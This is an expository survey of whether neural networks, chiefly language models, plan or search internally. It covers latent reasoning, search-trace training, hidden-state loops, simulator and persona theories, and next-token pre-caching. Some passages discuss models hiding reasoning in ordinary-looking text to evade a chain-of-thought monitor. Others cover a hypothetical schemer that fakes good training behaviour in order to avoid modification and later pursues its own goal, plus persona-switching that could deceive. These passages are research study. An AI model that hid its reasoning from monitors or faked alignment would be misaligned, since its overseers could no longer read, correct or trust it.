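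Both models did best when they could explain their reasoning first. When they had to answer with one letter, the order of the prompt mattered. If the instructions came before the list, a model could work out each value at the position of its item and only had to compare them at the end. GPT-4-turbo had some success and GPT-3.5-turbo had none. If the instructions came after the list, the model had to use the last few positions to both retrieve and compare the items, and both models failed. This fits Roger's argument, but GPT-4-turbo also struggled to find even a single item's value when the instructions came last, so the failure may come more from retrieval than from comparison. Mallen ran the experiment in a day and barely adjusted the prompts.

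Later studies have mostly tested whether models can combine facts without writing out the intermediate step. "In what year was the author of *Emma* born?" is a two-hop question, because the model first needs the author's name. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports on models, including GPT-4o, that were fine-tuned on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out the link, but could succeed when one of the facts was real. The training text can't already link an invented fact to a real one, so success with such a pair is evidence of an internal step rather than a memorised answer.

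More recent models do better on real facts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested them in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. According to Redwood Research, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of his two-hop questions and 3.9% of his three-hop questions. The table compares two models from 2025, with and without meaningless filler (the numbers from 1 to 300) between the question and the answer.

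| Model | Two-hop, no filler | Two-hop, with filler | Three-hop, no filler | Three-hop, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

Gemini 3 Pro has no setting to turn off its reasoning, so Greenblatt worked around this by starting the model's answer for it. In a related Redwood Research test, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. Models released before 2024 had shown no such benefit.

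Filler complicates the argument from depth. The numbers from 1 to 300 are the same for every question, so they can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer. They add token positions but hardly any sequential steps. If accuracy still rises, some of what limited these models was too little parallel computation rather than too little depth. The extra positions may let the same circuit run on several candidates at once, which would ease the problem Roger described. Repeating the question helps about as much as filler. Every word in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, including the later words that the causal mask hid from it the first time.

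None of these questions requires a search as the three-part test defines it, because combining two facts doesn't involve comparing options. The results do show that the amount of computation a model can do without writing it out depends on the model and the prompt, and that it has grown. Language models can now do more than trivial things without a chain of thought. On star graphs, though, GPT-5.4 manages only one more step than GPT-4o when the prompt contains no examples.

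### Training on written searches

A model can learn to search in text by ordinary next-token prediction if its training sequences are records of searches. Searchformer, a transformer from 2024, learned from the written-out steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. It was then trained further to produce shorter records that still led to a good plan. *Stream of Search*, also from 2024, trained a language model on complete attempts at a number puzzle, including wrong turns and backtracking.

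Behavioural cloning here copies the process of searching as well as its result. ChessBench's labels contain only Stockfish's conclusions, so a network trained on them has to learn its own method of getting from the position to the answer. A record of a search breaks the process of reaching an answer into small steps, each easy to predict from the text so far. Where a search could equally well have gone to any of several vertices, the network has to divide its probability among them, as at the road junction.

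A network trained on recorded searches can generalize beyond them. Ma and Sojoudi trained their two-layer network on one 16-vertex graph shape and tested it on 64,325 situations from 300 random graphs. With enough training, it chose a valid move in all of them. In Kim, Zeng and colleagues' *Transformers in the Dark* (2026), an outside program expands a tree and reports how promising each new branch is, and the transformer chooses where to look next. Transformers trained from scratch learned to approximate several search strategies, with some signs of success on deeper trees than those in training. Fine-tuning on records of searches also improved a pretrained language model. These models learned to direct a search but not to evaluate the options, because the outside program did that for them.

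Saparov and colleagues are more cautious about this line of work. They note that earlier transformers trained to imitate search, including the one in *Stream of Search*, fell short of the algorithms they imitated, and that nobody had tested whether more scale or training would close the gap.

### Plans written in action tokens

A robot policy can also write out a plan in the vocabulary it uses for movements. The policy in *Coarse-to-Control* outputs planning tokens before the tokens that move the arm. Each step of the plan summarises a stretch of future movement as the sum of its small shifts and the final state of the gripper, so a step might specify a movement 12 centimetres to the left ending with the gripper closed. The policy then predicts the detailed movements with the plan in its context, and the robot carries out only the detailed movements.

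On the LIBERO benchmark, the success rate rose from 96.45% without a plan to 97.55% with a plan covering 40 time steps and 97.90% with one covering 160. The longer plan produced 29 more successes than no plan in 2,000 test episodes. On a group of long tasks, the 40-step plan made no difference and the 160-step plan added 0.8 percentage points.

The planning tokens describe one course of future movement. The policy doesn't write a second plan and choose between them, so if it compares any options, it does so before or while it writes the plan. Predicting the plan may also have produced the gain by improving what the network learned in training, even if the detailed movements depend little on the plan when the policy runs. To test whether the movements depend on the plan, an experimenter could replace it with one for a different target and check whether the arm goes there.

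### Loops that bypass the text

Some models feed their intermediate results back to the first layer without writing them as text. Coconut does this by using the final hidden state at the last position as the next input. This is the vector from which the network would normally compute its token scores. CODI trains a model to compress a written chain of thought into vectors of this kind. As in written reasoning, the model applies its weights repeatedly to earlier results, but it produces no text for the intermediate steps.

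A hidden state can also carry more information than a token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits and commits the model to that token, while a vector with thousands of entries could in principle keep several options open at once. However, methods that reason in hidden states often do worse than written reasoning on tasks such as arithmetic, where intermediate numbers must be exact.

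Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, mix the two. At each step, a small added module decides whether the next input $e_{t+1}$ is a written token or the hidden state $h_t$:

$$e_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \text{embedding of the written token} & \text{if the module chooses text,} \\ h_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The training examples kept the most important 20% of the tokens in each reasoning step and replaced each stretch between them with a single hidden step. Compared with earlier methods that write out none of their reasoning, average accuracy was 9.6% higher in relative terms for GPT-2 and 5.1% higher for Llama-3.2-1B, with reasoning of similar length. Writing down the crucial items seems to prevent the gradual loss of precision that can occur in a chain of vectors. These are small models, so the results may not carry over to large ones.

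Hidden loops remove the limit that the argument from depth relies on. If the vectors are unreadable, opaque serial depth grows in proportion to the number of hidden steps, and 100 steps in a model like Gemma 3 27B would give a bound of more than a million operations. The bound depends heavily on whether people can read the vectors, which is an empirical question. DiffusionGemma, for example, produces text by refining many tokens together over a series of steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound on its opaque serial depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the states between steps are unreadable, and at 1.1 times if they are readable. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* makes the measure usable in practice, to support a proposal that AI companies disclose how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow.

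### Whether the written reasoning decides the action

In Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer network, the text determines the next move and is the only record of visited vertices. Deleting the visit to vertex 2 from the sequence 1, 2, 1 would restore that vertex's score of 2, and the network might enter the dead end again. The network therefore compares the two branches over several forward passes, which the text connects.

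A language model's search need not happen in the text it generates. GPT-5.4 can sometimes solve a five-step star graph without writing out any steps, so when it does write a derivation for such a graph, it may already have the answer. Under the argument from depth, a model needs intermediate text only for tasks that exceed what one forward pass can do. For tasks within that limit, the text may contribute to the choice or follow from a choice the network has already made.

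Even where the text is necessary, it may contain only part of the search. Suppose a model writes about four of 32 legal chess moves and then plays the best of the four. Most of the selection happened before the written comparison began, as in NicholasKees and janus's example of the threatened queen. Heuristics or a brief comparison within the layers could have narrowed the 32 moves to four, and the text wouldn't show which.

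The words might also carry something other than their ordinary meaning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a readable token shows part of the computation but doesn't explain the algorithm. They expect the text to be informative mainly because models learn to write by predicting human writing, so a step in a chain of thought tends to serve the same purpose it would for a person. They cite tests in which models that needed a chain of thought for a task struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor. But a transformer could in principle encode hidden information in ordinary-looking text and use it later, and they expect that fine-tuning would eventually teach a model to do this. Reinforcement learning on hard problems also rewards tokens for leading to correct answers, whether or not a person can follow them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this has so far shaped chains of thought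 less than pretraining has, but that it could make them harder to interpret if developers scale it up.

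## The view that any goal belongs to the predicted author

If a chain of thought resembles human reasoning because the model learned to predict human writing, any goal in that text may also belong to a predicted writer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained only on prediction continues the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. The goal and plan in this continuation are David's. Linda has a conflicting goal in the same text, and a different opening could have produced a generous David.

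On this view, the network pursues none of its characters' goals, much as the laws of physics govern how both a burglar and a police officer move without favouring either. In terminology that spread in 2022, such a network is a simulator and the characters it produces are simulacra.

### Inferring who is writing

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes two claims. While predicting text, a language model sometimes infers part of what its author believes, wants and intends. These inferred properties then affect the continuation, much as an author's own beliefs and intentions affect what the author writes. An ideal predictor would combine the possible authors as

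$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_z P(z \mid c)\,p(x \mid z, c),$$

where $x$ is the next token, $c$ is the context and $z$ is a possible author. The drivers at the junction were a case with two kinds of author, expert and novice.

To illustrate the claims, Andreas built an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe both, including the contradictions. Each article contains ten statements by one author. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote them. From the network's state at the fifth token, a linear probe identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. If the two sets are the same size and don't overlap, and each token is one statement, no method could do noticeably better, because one in 16 of the authors who believe both sets would by chance draw their first five statements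 from the same set.

The network as a whole has no consistent beliefs, but its text becomes more consistent with a single author as it writes. Under the same assumptions, its first statement is equally likely to come from A or B. After one statement from A, the next comes from A with probability 83%, and after five, with probability 98%. This is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, but here it keeps the article consistent. Andreas could also choose the author directly by starting the network from its average state for articles by A authors, which produced text consistent with such an author 89% of the time.

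Andreas finds similar effects in models of real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million product reviews and found one neuron that predicted whether a review was positive with 92% accuracy. Fixing this neuron at a high or low value changed how positive the network's own reviews were. Lin and colleagues compared prompts for questions that people often answer wrongly. Language models answered about 38% truthfully after a standard prompt, 58% after one that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and less than 20% after one full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained facts about the questions, so the difference came from the kind of author they suggested. Still, a favourable attitude or a habit of telling the truth is much simpler than a goal that requires planning.

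Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, argue that because what people write depends on their surroundings, a good predictor must model not only the author but also the world and how text from it ends up in the training data. They expect it to model the author's immediate environment in more detail than distant events. They also broadly accept the prediction orthogonality thesis, the idea that such a model can predict agents with any goal, including agents less capable than itself.

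### Where a search would get its standard

On this view, a simulator that searches internally does so to predict someone who plans. The search could happen across layers, across token positions or in generated text, as on the other views, but it would compare options by a standard that comes from the context rather than from an objective fixed in the weights.

Suppose again that chess moves A, B and C lead to positions worth 3, 7 and 5 to the player. If the prompt describes someone who wants to win, the best prediction is B. If it describes a father who wants to lose to his daughter as quickly as possible, the best prediction is A. A network with one shared search could compute 3, 7 and 5 in both cases, then pick the highest value for the first player and the lowest for the father. This suggests a test for whether the same circuit serves different goals:

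- Disabling the components that compute where the moves lead should disrupt the choice under both prompts.
- Replacing the father's goal in the activations with the other player's should change the choice from A to B and leave the three values alone.
- Raising the stored value of A from 3 to 8 should make the first player switch from B to A, and the father from A to C.

If the network used different components for each prompt, it would probably have separate rules for the two kinds of player. If part of its ranking stayed the same whatever goal the prompt described, it might have a standard of its own. Leela's network has a fixed standard, because its late layers favour safe moves even though nothing in its input specifies safety as a goal.

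The third prediction matters most for showing that there is a search. A lookup table can change its action to suit a request, as a policy conditioned on returns does, but it would not respond correctly if the value of one of the moves were changed.

### Subgoals in networks that predict actions

An experiment on networks that predict actions rather than text comes close to this test. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, recorded agents that had to visit coloured cells in a set order while avoiding walls. Some agents moved on a 7-by-7 grid, and others controlled a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. The researchers then trained networks from scratch to predict the agents' actions and observations, with a separate loss weight for the observations. The recordings contained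 no rewards and no labels for where an agent was heading, so the networks had to infer its destination from its movements.

In the grid network, linear probes recovered the agent's current subgoal with growing confidence as its movements revealed more. To test whether the subgoals could direct behaviour, Kobayashi and colleagues froze each network and trained a small controller for each subgoal. At one layer, the controller changes the residual stream $e$ by

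$$e \leftarrow e + U e,$$

where $U$ is a matrix learned for that subgoal. The researchers then switched the controllers on in the right order by hand, and the networks completed new tasks at a high rate. The grid network had trained on tasks with three subgoals, and the new task had six. None of the steps from one subgoal to the next in the new task occurred in the training tasks.

The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could still read the subgoals close to the output. This suggests that the later layers turn a subgoal into individual movements. A linear change to the activations can't by itself compute a route around randomly placed walls, so the frozen network must compute much of the route, whichever subgoal is active.

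The result supports the idea of shared machinery, but it isn't quite the test described above. The goals came from inserted controllers rather than prompts, and the researchers had trained those controllers on further recordings of more skilled agents. The researchers also didn't check whether the policy assigned values to competing routes. A rule such as "move towards the selected colour unless a wall is in the way" might explain much of the behaviour without a search.

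### An optimizer behind the characters

A network that produces many characters could still have a goal of its own. *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs*, a forum post, imagines a network whose algorithm is to simulate a demon called Azazel, tell him that he is inside a language model and output whatever he chooses. Azazel, who wants paperclips, predicts text accurately during training so that gradient descent doesn't remove him, then starts working towards paperclips once people rely on the model. Until then, the network would produce the same variety of characters as a network without a hidden goal, so its ability to play both David and Linda can't rule Azazel out.

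One commenter replies that a program that just predicts text should be simpler than one that simulates a brilliant schemer who decides to predict text. Hubinger and colleagues make a more careful version of this argument. An honest predictor and a schemer both need a good model of the world, so which is simpler depends on how much more it takes to specify each one's goal. "Predict the next token" takes very little, while "satisfy human preferences" would take a lot. They acknowledge that the predictor also needs some specification of which data it is predicting, but still consider prediction the easiest objective they know of to instil reliably.

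This makes Azazel less likely if training favours simple programs. But another commenter points out that gradient descent doesn't draw programs at random and keep those with a low loss. An argument about the simplest program is therefore only indirect evidence about what training finds.

An internal optimizer could also serve prediction itself. A model predicting tomorrow's posts on a forum can't represent the whole world in equal detail, so it has to concentrate on what matters for those posts. Hubinger and colleagues think any competent predictor must manage its computation this way, which would make it a mesa-optimizer "in some capacity". It would optimize for predictive accuracy, whichever author it was predicting. A researcher who found such a process might mistake it for the network's own plan for the world, or for the predicted author's.

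However, managing computation needn't involve a search. Attention brings in information from some positions and largely ignores others, but it would pass the three-part test only if the network represented several ways to use its computation and compared them. One commenter on the forum post put the chance that training tends to produce some weak form of mesa-optimization above 90%, but was 75% confident that text predictors without further training don't tend to develop optimizers that act as agents. These are personal guesses, but they show why a yes-or-no answer about mesa-optimizers can mislead.

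### Predicting a planner without planning

The word "simulator" describes what a network outputs, and the network can get the output right without reproducing the author's reasoning. Another commenter on the forum post suggests that language models mostly match the context against a huge store of shallow patterns. ChessBench's networks, for example, learned to approximate Stockfish's conclusions in one forward pass, without copying the process that produced them. Andreas also acknowledges that a fixed depth limits planning.

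Hubinger and colleagues reply that a loose collection of heuristics would not be enough at a human level of ability, because predicting people should require some degree of optimization. This argument is about what such a model would need, so it doesn't establish how much optimization current models do.

A better reply is that the model can predict both the author's reasoning and its result. The predicted author's search would then happen in the chain of thought, even if no single forward pass contained it. Hubinger and colleagues add that written reasoning is evidence that the author reasons well, so the model predicts a better reasoner.

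When people reason through a problem, they divide it into parts that are easy for people, but some of those parts may be hard for the model. The model could do better by dividing problems to suit its own strengths. Its text would then differ from what any human author would write, and ordinary prediction does little to encourage that.

### What reward training changes

Developers now train leading language models on reward after training them on prediction. Reward training can provide that reason, because it favours outputs that score well even if no author in the training data would have written them. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues were already unsure whether their account was the best for models trained on human feedback.

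Marks and colleagues argue that much of the account still holds. In their persona selection model, a network learns to produce many personas through prediction, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They describe a range of views on whether the network could also have goals outside the personas. On the operating-system view, the network only runs the Assistant, and any goals are the Assistant's. On the opposite view, the network is a shoggoth, an alien creature that has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask.

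The router view lies in between. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn a simple mechanism that switches between personas until one holds the user's attention. This mechanism would search over personas using a standard that doesn't belong to any of them.

The same mechanism could deceive people even when the character isn't deceptive. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 instead of making a well-informed character lie.

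Most of the evidence that later training selects among existing representations concerns personality. Marks and colleagues describe a study by Wang and colleagues of versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow tasks. The feature that most strongly controlled this behaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Anthropic found that personas in three models differed mainly in how much they resembled an assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, the direction that represents this difference also exists in versions of these models trained only on prediction, where it represents helpful human characters.

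Other results show that later training can change how a model continues a user's message. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that promised a harmless probability problem if a coin came up heads and a request for help with mass poisoning if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the model generally favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the version trained only on prediction stayed near 50% for most of them. Because the model was completing the user's words, a preference of the Assistant had affected text that wasn't the Assistant's. This counts against the idea that the trained model is still a pure predictor. But it could mean that the network has acquired the preference itself, that the Assistant's traits affect how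 the model writes other characters, or that the model now predicts stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer.

Evidence about new abilities is mixed, and all of it comes from studies that Marks and colleagues cite:

- Minder and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of features in their setting were specific to the model after later training.
- Guo and colleagues found that language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their original training data.
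- Donoway and colleagues found that small pretrained models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability from scratch.

The feature count is weak evidence about planning, because a new procedure could consist mainly of new connections between old features. The chess result is more relevant, since hard puzzles often depend on later moves. But solving them doesn't show whether the models learned to search or learned better rules.

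Reward can create planning machinery in some networks, as it did in the Sokoban agents, which had no recorded author to predict. But a language model may already have learned ways to produce a character who plans through prediction. Marks and colleagues expect reward training to reuse these, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. They also think that far more reward training would give new machinery more opportunity to form. Their impression was that their account had not become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this training.

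### Rewarding subgoals instead of single actions

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested how reward could be used with subgoals that a network had already learned through prediction. Their agent received a reward only after completing a whole sequence of targets. When the pretrained network chose one action at a time, it succeeded about once in a million attempts. Fine-tuning it with a version of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method common for language models, therefore failed. The network kept reproducing familiar sequences and didn't combine subgoals in new ways.

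They then added a metacontroller, a second network that learned to generate the controllers without subgoal labels. It produces a code $z_t$ for the controller at each step by

$$z_t = \beta_t\,\tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1},$$

where $\tilde z_t$ is a proposed new code and $\beta_t$ lies between 0 and 1. A value near 0 keeps the current controller, and a value near 1 replaces it. During this stage, the metacontroller could see the whole recording, including what the agent did later. It learned to switch controllers almost exactly when the recorded agent changed subgoals.

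For reinforcement learning, the researchers replaced the part that saw the future with a policy that saw only the past, and kept everything else fixed. The policy now made one choice for each subgoal instead of one for each movement. If it picked at random among the grid's four subgoals, and the network always reached the one it picked, the right sequence of six would come up once in $4^6 = 4{,}096$ attempts. This method reached a high success rate in both environments, and none of the alternatives they tried did so within a million episodes. One alternative, which forced the metacontroller to choose again at every step, succeeded fairly often at first but didn't improve.

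Success in reinforcement learning depended on the original training on prediction. When Kobayashi and colleagues instead trained the metacontroller and the action predictor together from the start, the metacontroller usually switched controllers only once, at the beginning of a sequence, and reinforcement learning then had almost no success.

In the successful runs, reward training selected and ordered subgoals that the network had learned through prediction. The network's weights were frozen, so reward training couldn't build new planning machinery inside it. The policy also found the right order by trial and error, which doesn't require comparing possible orders before acting. Developers usually let reward training change a language model's weights, and language models may succeed often enough for ordinary reward training to work. Kobayashi and colleagues leave applying their method to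 language models for future research.

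## Does the next-token loss reward computing further ahead?

Kobayashi and colleagues trained their networks to predict one step at a time, yet the networks came to represent subgoals many movements away. The next-token loss can reward computing further ahead, even though it scores each prediction only on the token that comes next, because the positions in a sequence are connected and later tokens influence what the network learns to compute earlier.

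### How a later loss reaches an earlier position

If position 5 in a sequence attends to position 2, the prediction at position 5 depends on the activations at position 2. If different activations at position 2 would have improved that prediction, gradient descent changes the weights to produce them, even if they don't improve the prediction at position 2.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out by treating the weights as if each position $i$ had its own copy, $\theta_i$. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the gradient for the shared weights is

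$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j.$$

The terms with $i = j$ improve each position's own prediction, while those with $i < j$ change what an earlier position computes to improve a later prediction. A sequence of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 terms with $i = j$ and 499,500 with $i < j$, though many of those 499,500 may be tiny.

This influence passes only through activations. The tokens in training come from the recording, so a later loss can't change which token comes next. The loss therefore rewards preparing for later tokens, but not steering towards ones that are easier to predict. At the road junction, the best probability for left is still 0.7, even if the road on the left is much more predictable.

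### Preparation and by-products

Earlier activations can contain information about later tokens for two reasons. One is pre-caching, in which the network computes something the present prediction doesn't need because a later prediction will need it. The other is breadcrumbs, which are features that help the present prediction and also happen to help later ones. For example, a network may represent that a text is about music because this helps it predict the next word, and then use the same feature ten words later.

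A probe can't distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, because it finds the information either way. Wu and colleagues separated them by removing the terms with $i < j$ during training. In this "myopic" training, later positions can still read earlier activations, but their losses can't change how the network computes those activations, so any useful information there is a breadcrumb. The increase in loss over ordinary training measures how much pre-caching helps.

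They first built a task that calls for preparation. At each position, the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to predict

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n.$$

When the switch is off, the answer is $x_n$. When it is on, the answer requires the sines of ten earlier numbers, which are hard for a two-layer network to compute all at once. The task is much easier if each position computes its own sine in the first layer, even though the prediction at that position never uses it.

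Ordinary training produced this solution. With $p = 0.3$, the loss (divided by $p$) was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic training and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. Probes could read the sine of the current number after the first layer, even with $p = 0.01$, when any given sine has a 90% chance of never being needed.

The results were different on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training and 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier positions at all. Myopic training kept 94% of the improvement that context brings, so most of what later positions used was breadcrumbs, information that earlier positions had computed for their own predictions. The ordinary network also sacrificed little accuracy on its present prediction to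 help later ones. A model that read the ordinary network's earlier activations, but optimised only its present prediction, reached a loss of 3.26, just 0.02 lower.

Pre-caching seems to matter more in larger models. In the Pythia language models, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew as model size increased from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models had already had ordinary pretraining, so part of the gap may come from disrupting what they had learned. The passages were also short, and preparation might help more over thousands of tokens.

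Even a clear case of pre-caching isn't a search, since computing a sine in advance doesn't involve comparing options. But a network would need some training signal to learn to search before its first action, and the terms with $i < j$ are one possible source.

### A first choice that training fails to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, constructed a case where this signal disappears. They used star graphs, as Xu and colleagues later did. The network reads the graph's edges in shuffled order, along with the centre and a goal at the end of one branch, and must output the whole path from the centre to the goal.

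Suppose there are five branches and the correct path is 7, 12, 31, 4, 9. In training, the network predicts each node with the correct earlier nodes in its context, a procedure called teacher forcing. To predict 31, it only has to find the edge that starts at 12. It can predict 4 after 31 and 9 after 4 the same way, without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer.

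The lookup doesn't work for the first choice, because five edges start at 7. The network has to trace the path back from 9 through 4 and 31 to 12. But it has already learned to predict the later nodes almost perfectly, so their losses are close to zero and produce almost no gradient for the computation at the centre. Only the loss on the first node still trains this choice, and it is $\ln 5 = 1.61$ for a network that guesses evenly among the branches.

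That loss does little to reward a partly correct procedure. If one of the three backward lookups is wrong, the result is still the wrong node. With ten candidate operations for each lookup, only one combination in 1,000 would lower the loss, and with ten lookups, only one in ten billion would. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that learning from the first node alone therefore takes exponentially long under certain assumptions. Those assumptions fail if, for example, the network starts with a tendency to repeat the same operation at each step.

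Their experiments matched this account. The researchers trained two transformers, one of them the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs. On new graphs with five branches of this length, the three networks produced the correct path 19.1% to 20.2% of the time, no better than choosing a branch at random. With two branches, accuracy was about 49%. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the networks followed that branch to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

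The policy makes its decisive mistake at the first step, on graphs of exactly the kind it trained on, so this failure isn't compounding error. The networks are also capable of the task, since they learned it almost perfectly when they had to output the path in reverse, starting from the goal.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also replaced the path in the input with uninformative placeholders, so that the network had to predict every node from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large then reached 99.0% accuracy with five branches. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as one would expect if it worked backwards. The two networks trained from scratch failed completely, so removing the cheat isn't always enough for a network to learn the task.

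They suspect that stories pose a similar problem, because a writer may need to decide on a hidden backstory before writing the conflict it explains. A model could learn to write the resolution from the earlier text without learning to plan for it. They didn't test this, and they acknowledge that the failure may not extend to ordinary text.

### Small changes that make the task learnable

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirmed that small transformers fail at the original task even on graphs of nine nodes with a constant supply of new examples. But several modest changes made it learnable with teacher forcing:

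- hiding or replacing some of the path's earlier nodes in the input;
- naming a random node on the branch as the target, instead of always the last;
- mixing branches of different lengths in the training data;
- training on certain branching trees and then testing on star graphs.

Frydenlund argues that each change breaks the task into smaller parts. If the target is 31, one backward lookup from it gives the correct first node, 12. A network can learn this step first and then extend it to more distant targets. The Clever Hans cheat is still available when the targets or lengths vary, so it can't explain the original failure on its own. However, none of the methods kept working as the graphs grew, and the tests went no further than five branches of 15 nodes.

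In another experiment, Frydenlund had the networks first list the start of every branch together with its end, which required following every branch but not choosing one. The networks usually listed the starts or the ends correctly but couldn't match them, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. The main difficulty therefore seems to be following a chain of edges internally, not choosing between branches.

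This makes the star graph weaker evidence about planning than it first appears. It mainly shows that networks struggle to learn a long chain of internal steps when training rewards only the final result, as Xu and colleagues also found.

The result also changes if the network has memorized the graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the individual edges of one fixed star graph and on the paths to some of its endpoints. The networks then had to find paths to other endpoints, with no edge list in the input. They could identify the first node on the path in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, in some cases with 100% accuracy, even when their path training covered only the first node.

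The networks had given similar vectors to nodes on the same branch. If $\Phi(v)$ is the vector for node $v$, the correct first node is the neighbour of the centre with the highest value of

$$\Phi(\text{neighbour})\cdot\Phi(\text{goal}).$$

This replaces up to ten lookups with one comparison of directions. The arrangement appeared even when the researchers trained only on single edges, so learning local facts can produce information about distant connections that no training example contains. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the arrangement to a known tendency in simpler networks, but don't have a full explanation for transformers. The comparison isn't clearly a search under the three-part test, because the scores come from a stored layout of the graph and the network needn't work out where each branch leads before it answers.

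### Beliefs about a hidden state

A more favourable argument for look-ahead starts from what accurate prediction requires. Suppose a driver is heading for either the town or the coast, and the network's only input is the driver's turns. Town-bound drivers turn left 80% of the time and coast-bound drivers 40%. If both destinations are equally likely at first, the probability that the driver is heading for the town rises to 67% after one left turn and 80% after two. The best prediction then gives another left turn a probability of $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.72$.

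The 80% is a belief state, a probability for each hidden state given everything observed so far. It also determines predictions further ahead. For instance, the chance that the next three turns will all be left is $0.8 \times 0.8^3 + 0.2 \times 0.4^3$, or 42%. If the hidden state can change, the belief $b$ after an observation $x$ becomes

$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_s b(s)\,P(x, s' \mid s)}{\sum_{s,\,r} b(s)\,P(x, r \mid s)},$$

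where $P(x, s' \mid s)$ is the probability of seeing $x$ and moving to state $s'$ from state $s$.

Shai and colleagues (2024) looked for such beliefs in transformers trained by next-token prediction on sequences from known hidden processes. They could recover an ideal observer's beliefs with a linear readout of the residual stream. These beliefs contained information about the whole future of the sequence, not just the next token.

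In the driving example, this information is a breadcrumb, because the network needs the belief for its next prediction and the same belief also determines later ones. Pre-caching would occur only where two beliefs imply the same next token but different later ones. Suppose every driver must go straight at the next crossing. The prediction there doesn't depend on the destination, but the turn after it does. A recurrent network with no access to the earlier turns would have to carry the belief through the crossing. A transformer could attend to the earlier turns again and recompute the belief, so the argument doesn't prove that a transformer must store it at every position.

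Shai and colleagues also studied a process in which different beliefs sometimes imply the same next token, and they recovered the distinctions between those beliefs by reading several layers together. Next-token training can therefore preserve information that isn't needed to predict the next token. But a model can hold a belief about where a driver is going without comparing routes. A search would use that belief, but a simple rule could use it too.

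### Alternatives that a network doesn't output

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) looked for information about routes that a network could have taken but didn't. Transformers were given graphs with two valid paths from start to goal and one decoy path. The three paths shared no intermediate nodes. Some networks were trained with next-token prediction and others with multi-token prediction, in which extra output heads also predict later tokens from the same position.

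The researchers compressed the activations computed before the answer into a small set of codes. They then measured how much knowing these codes reduces uncertainty about similar codes for each path, which is called mutual information. The ratios in the table compare the information about the valid path the network didn't output with the information about the decoy, and cover only problems the network solved.

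| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Multi-token | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

Short paths had four nodes and long paths six, including the start and the goal. All the ratios are above 1, so networks trained on either objective hold more information about the unused valid path than about the decoy. This is evidence that the networks represent several options, but not that they compare them. A network that traced edges back from the goal would find both valid paths and not the decoy, without evaluating either path. If the training answers used either valid path at random, the loss would also reward giving both some probability.

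The activations before the answer also held more information about the second intermediate node of a short path than about the first, which is consistent with the network working backwards. But on sentences from an artificial grammar, information about later predictions fell to about a fifth of its initial level by the tenth token ahead. How far ahead the network computes therefore seems to depend on the task. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two training objectives, and they caution that mutual information isn't a direct measure of planning.

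### Rewarding later tokens directly

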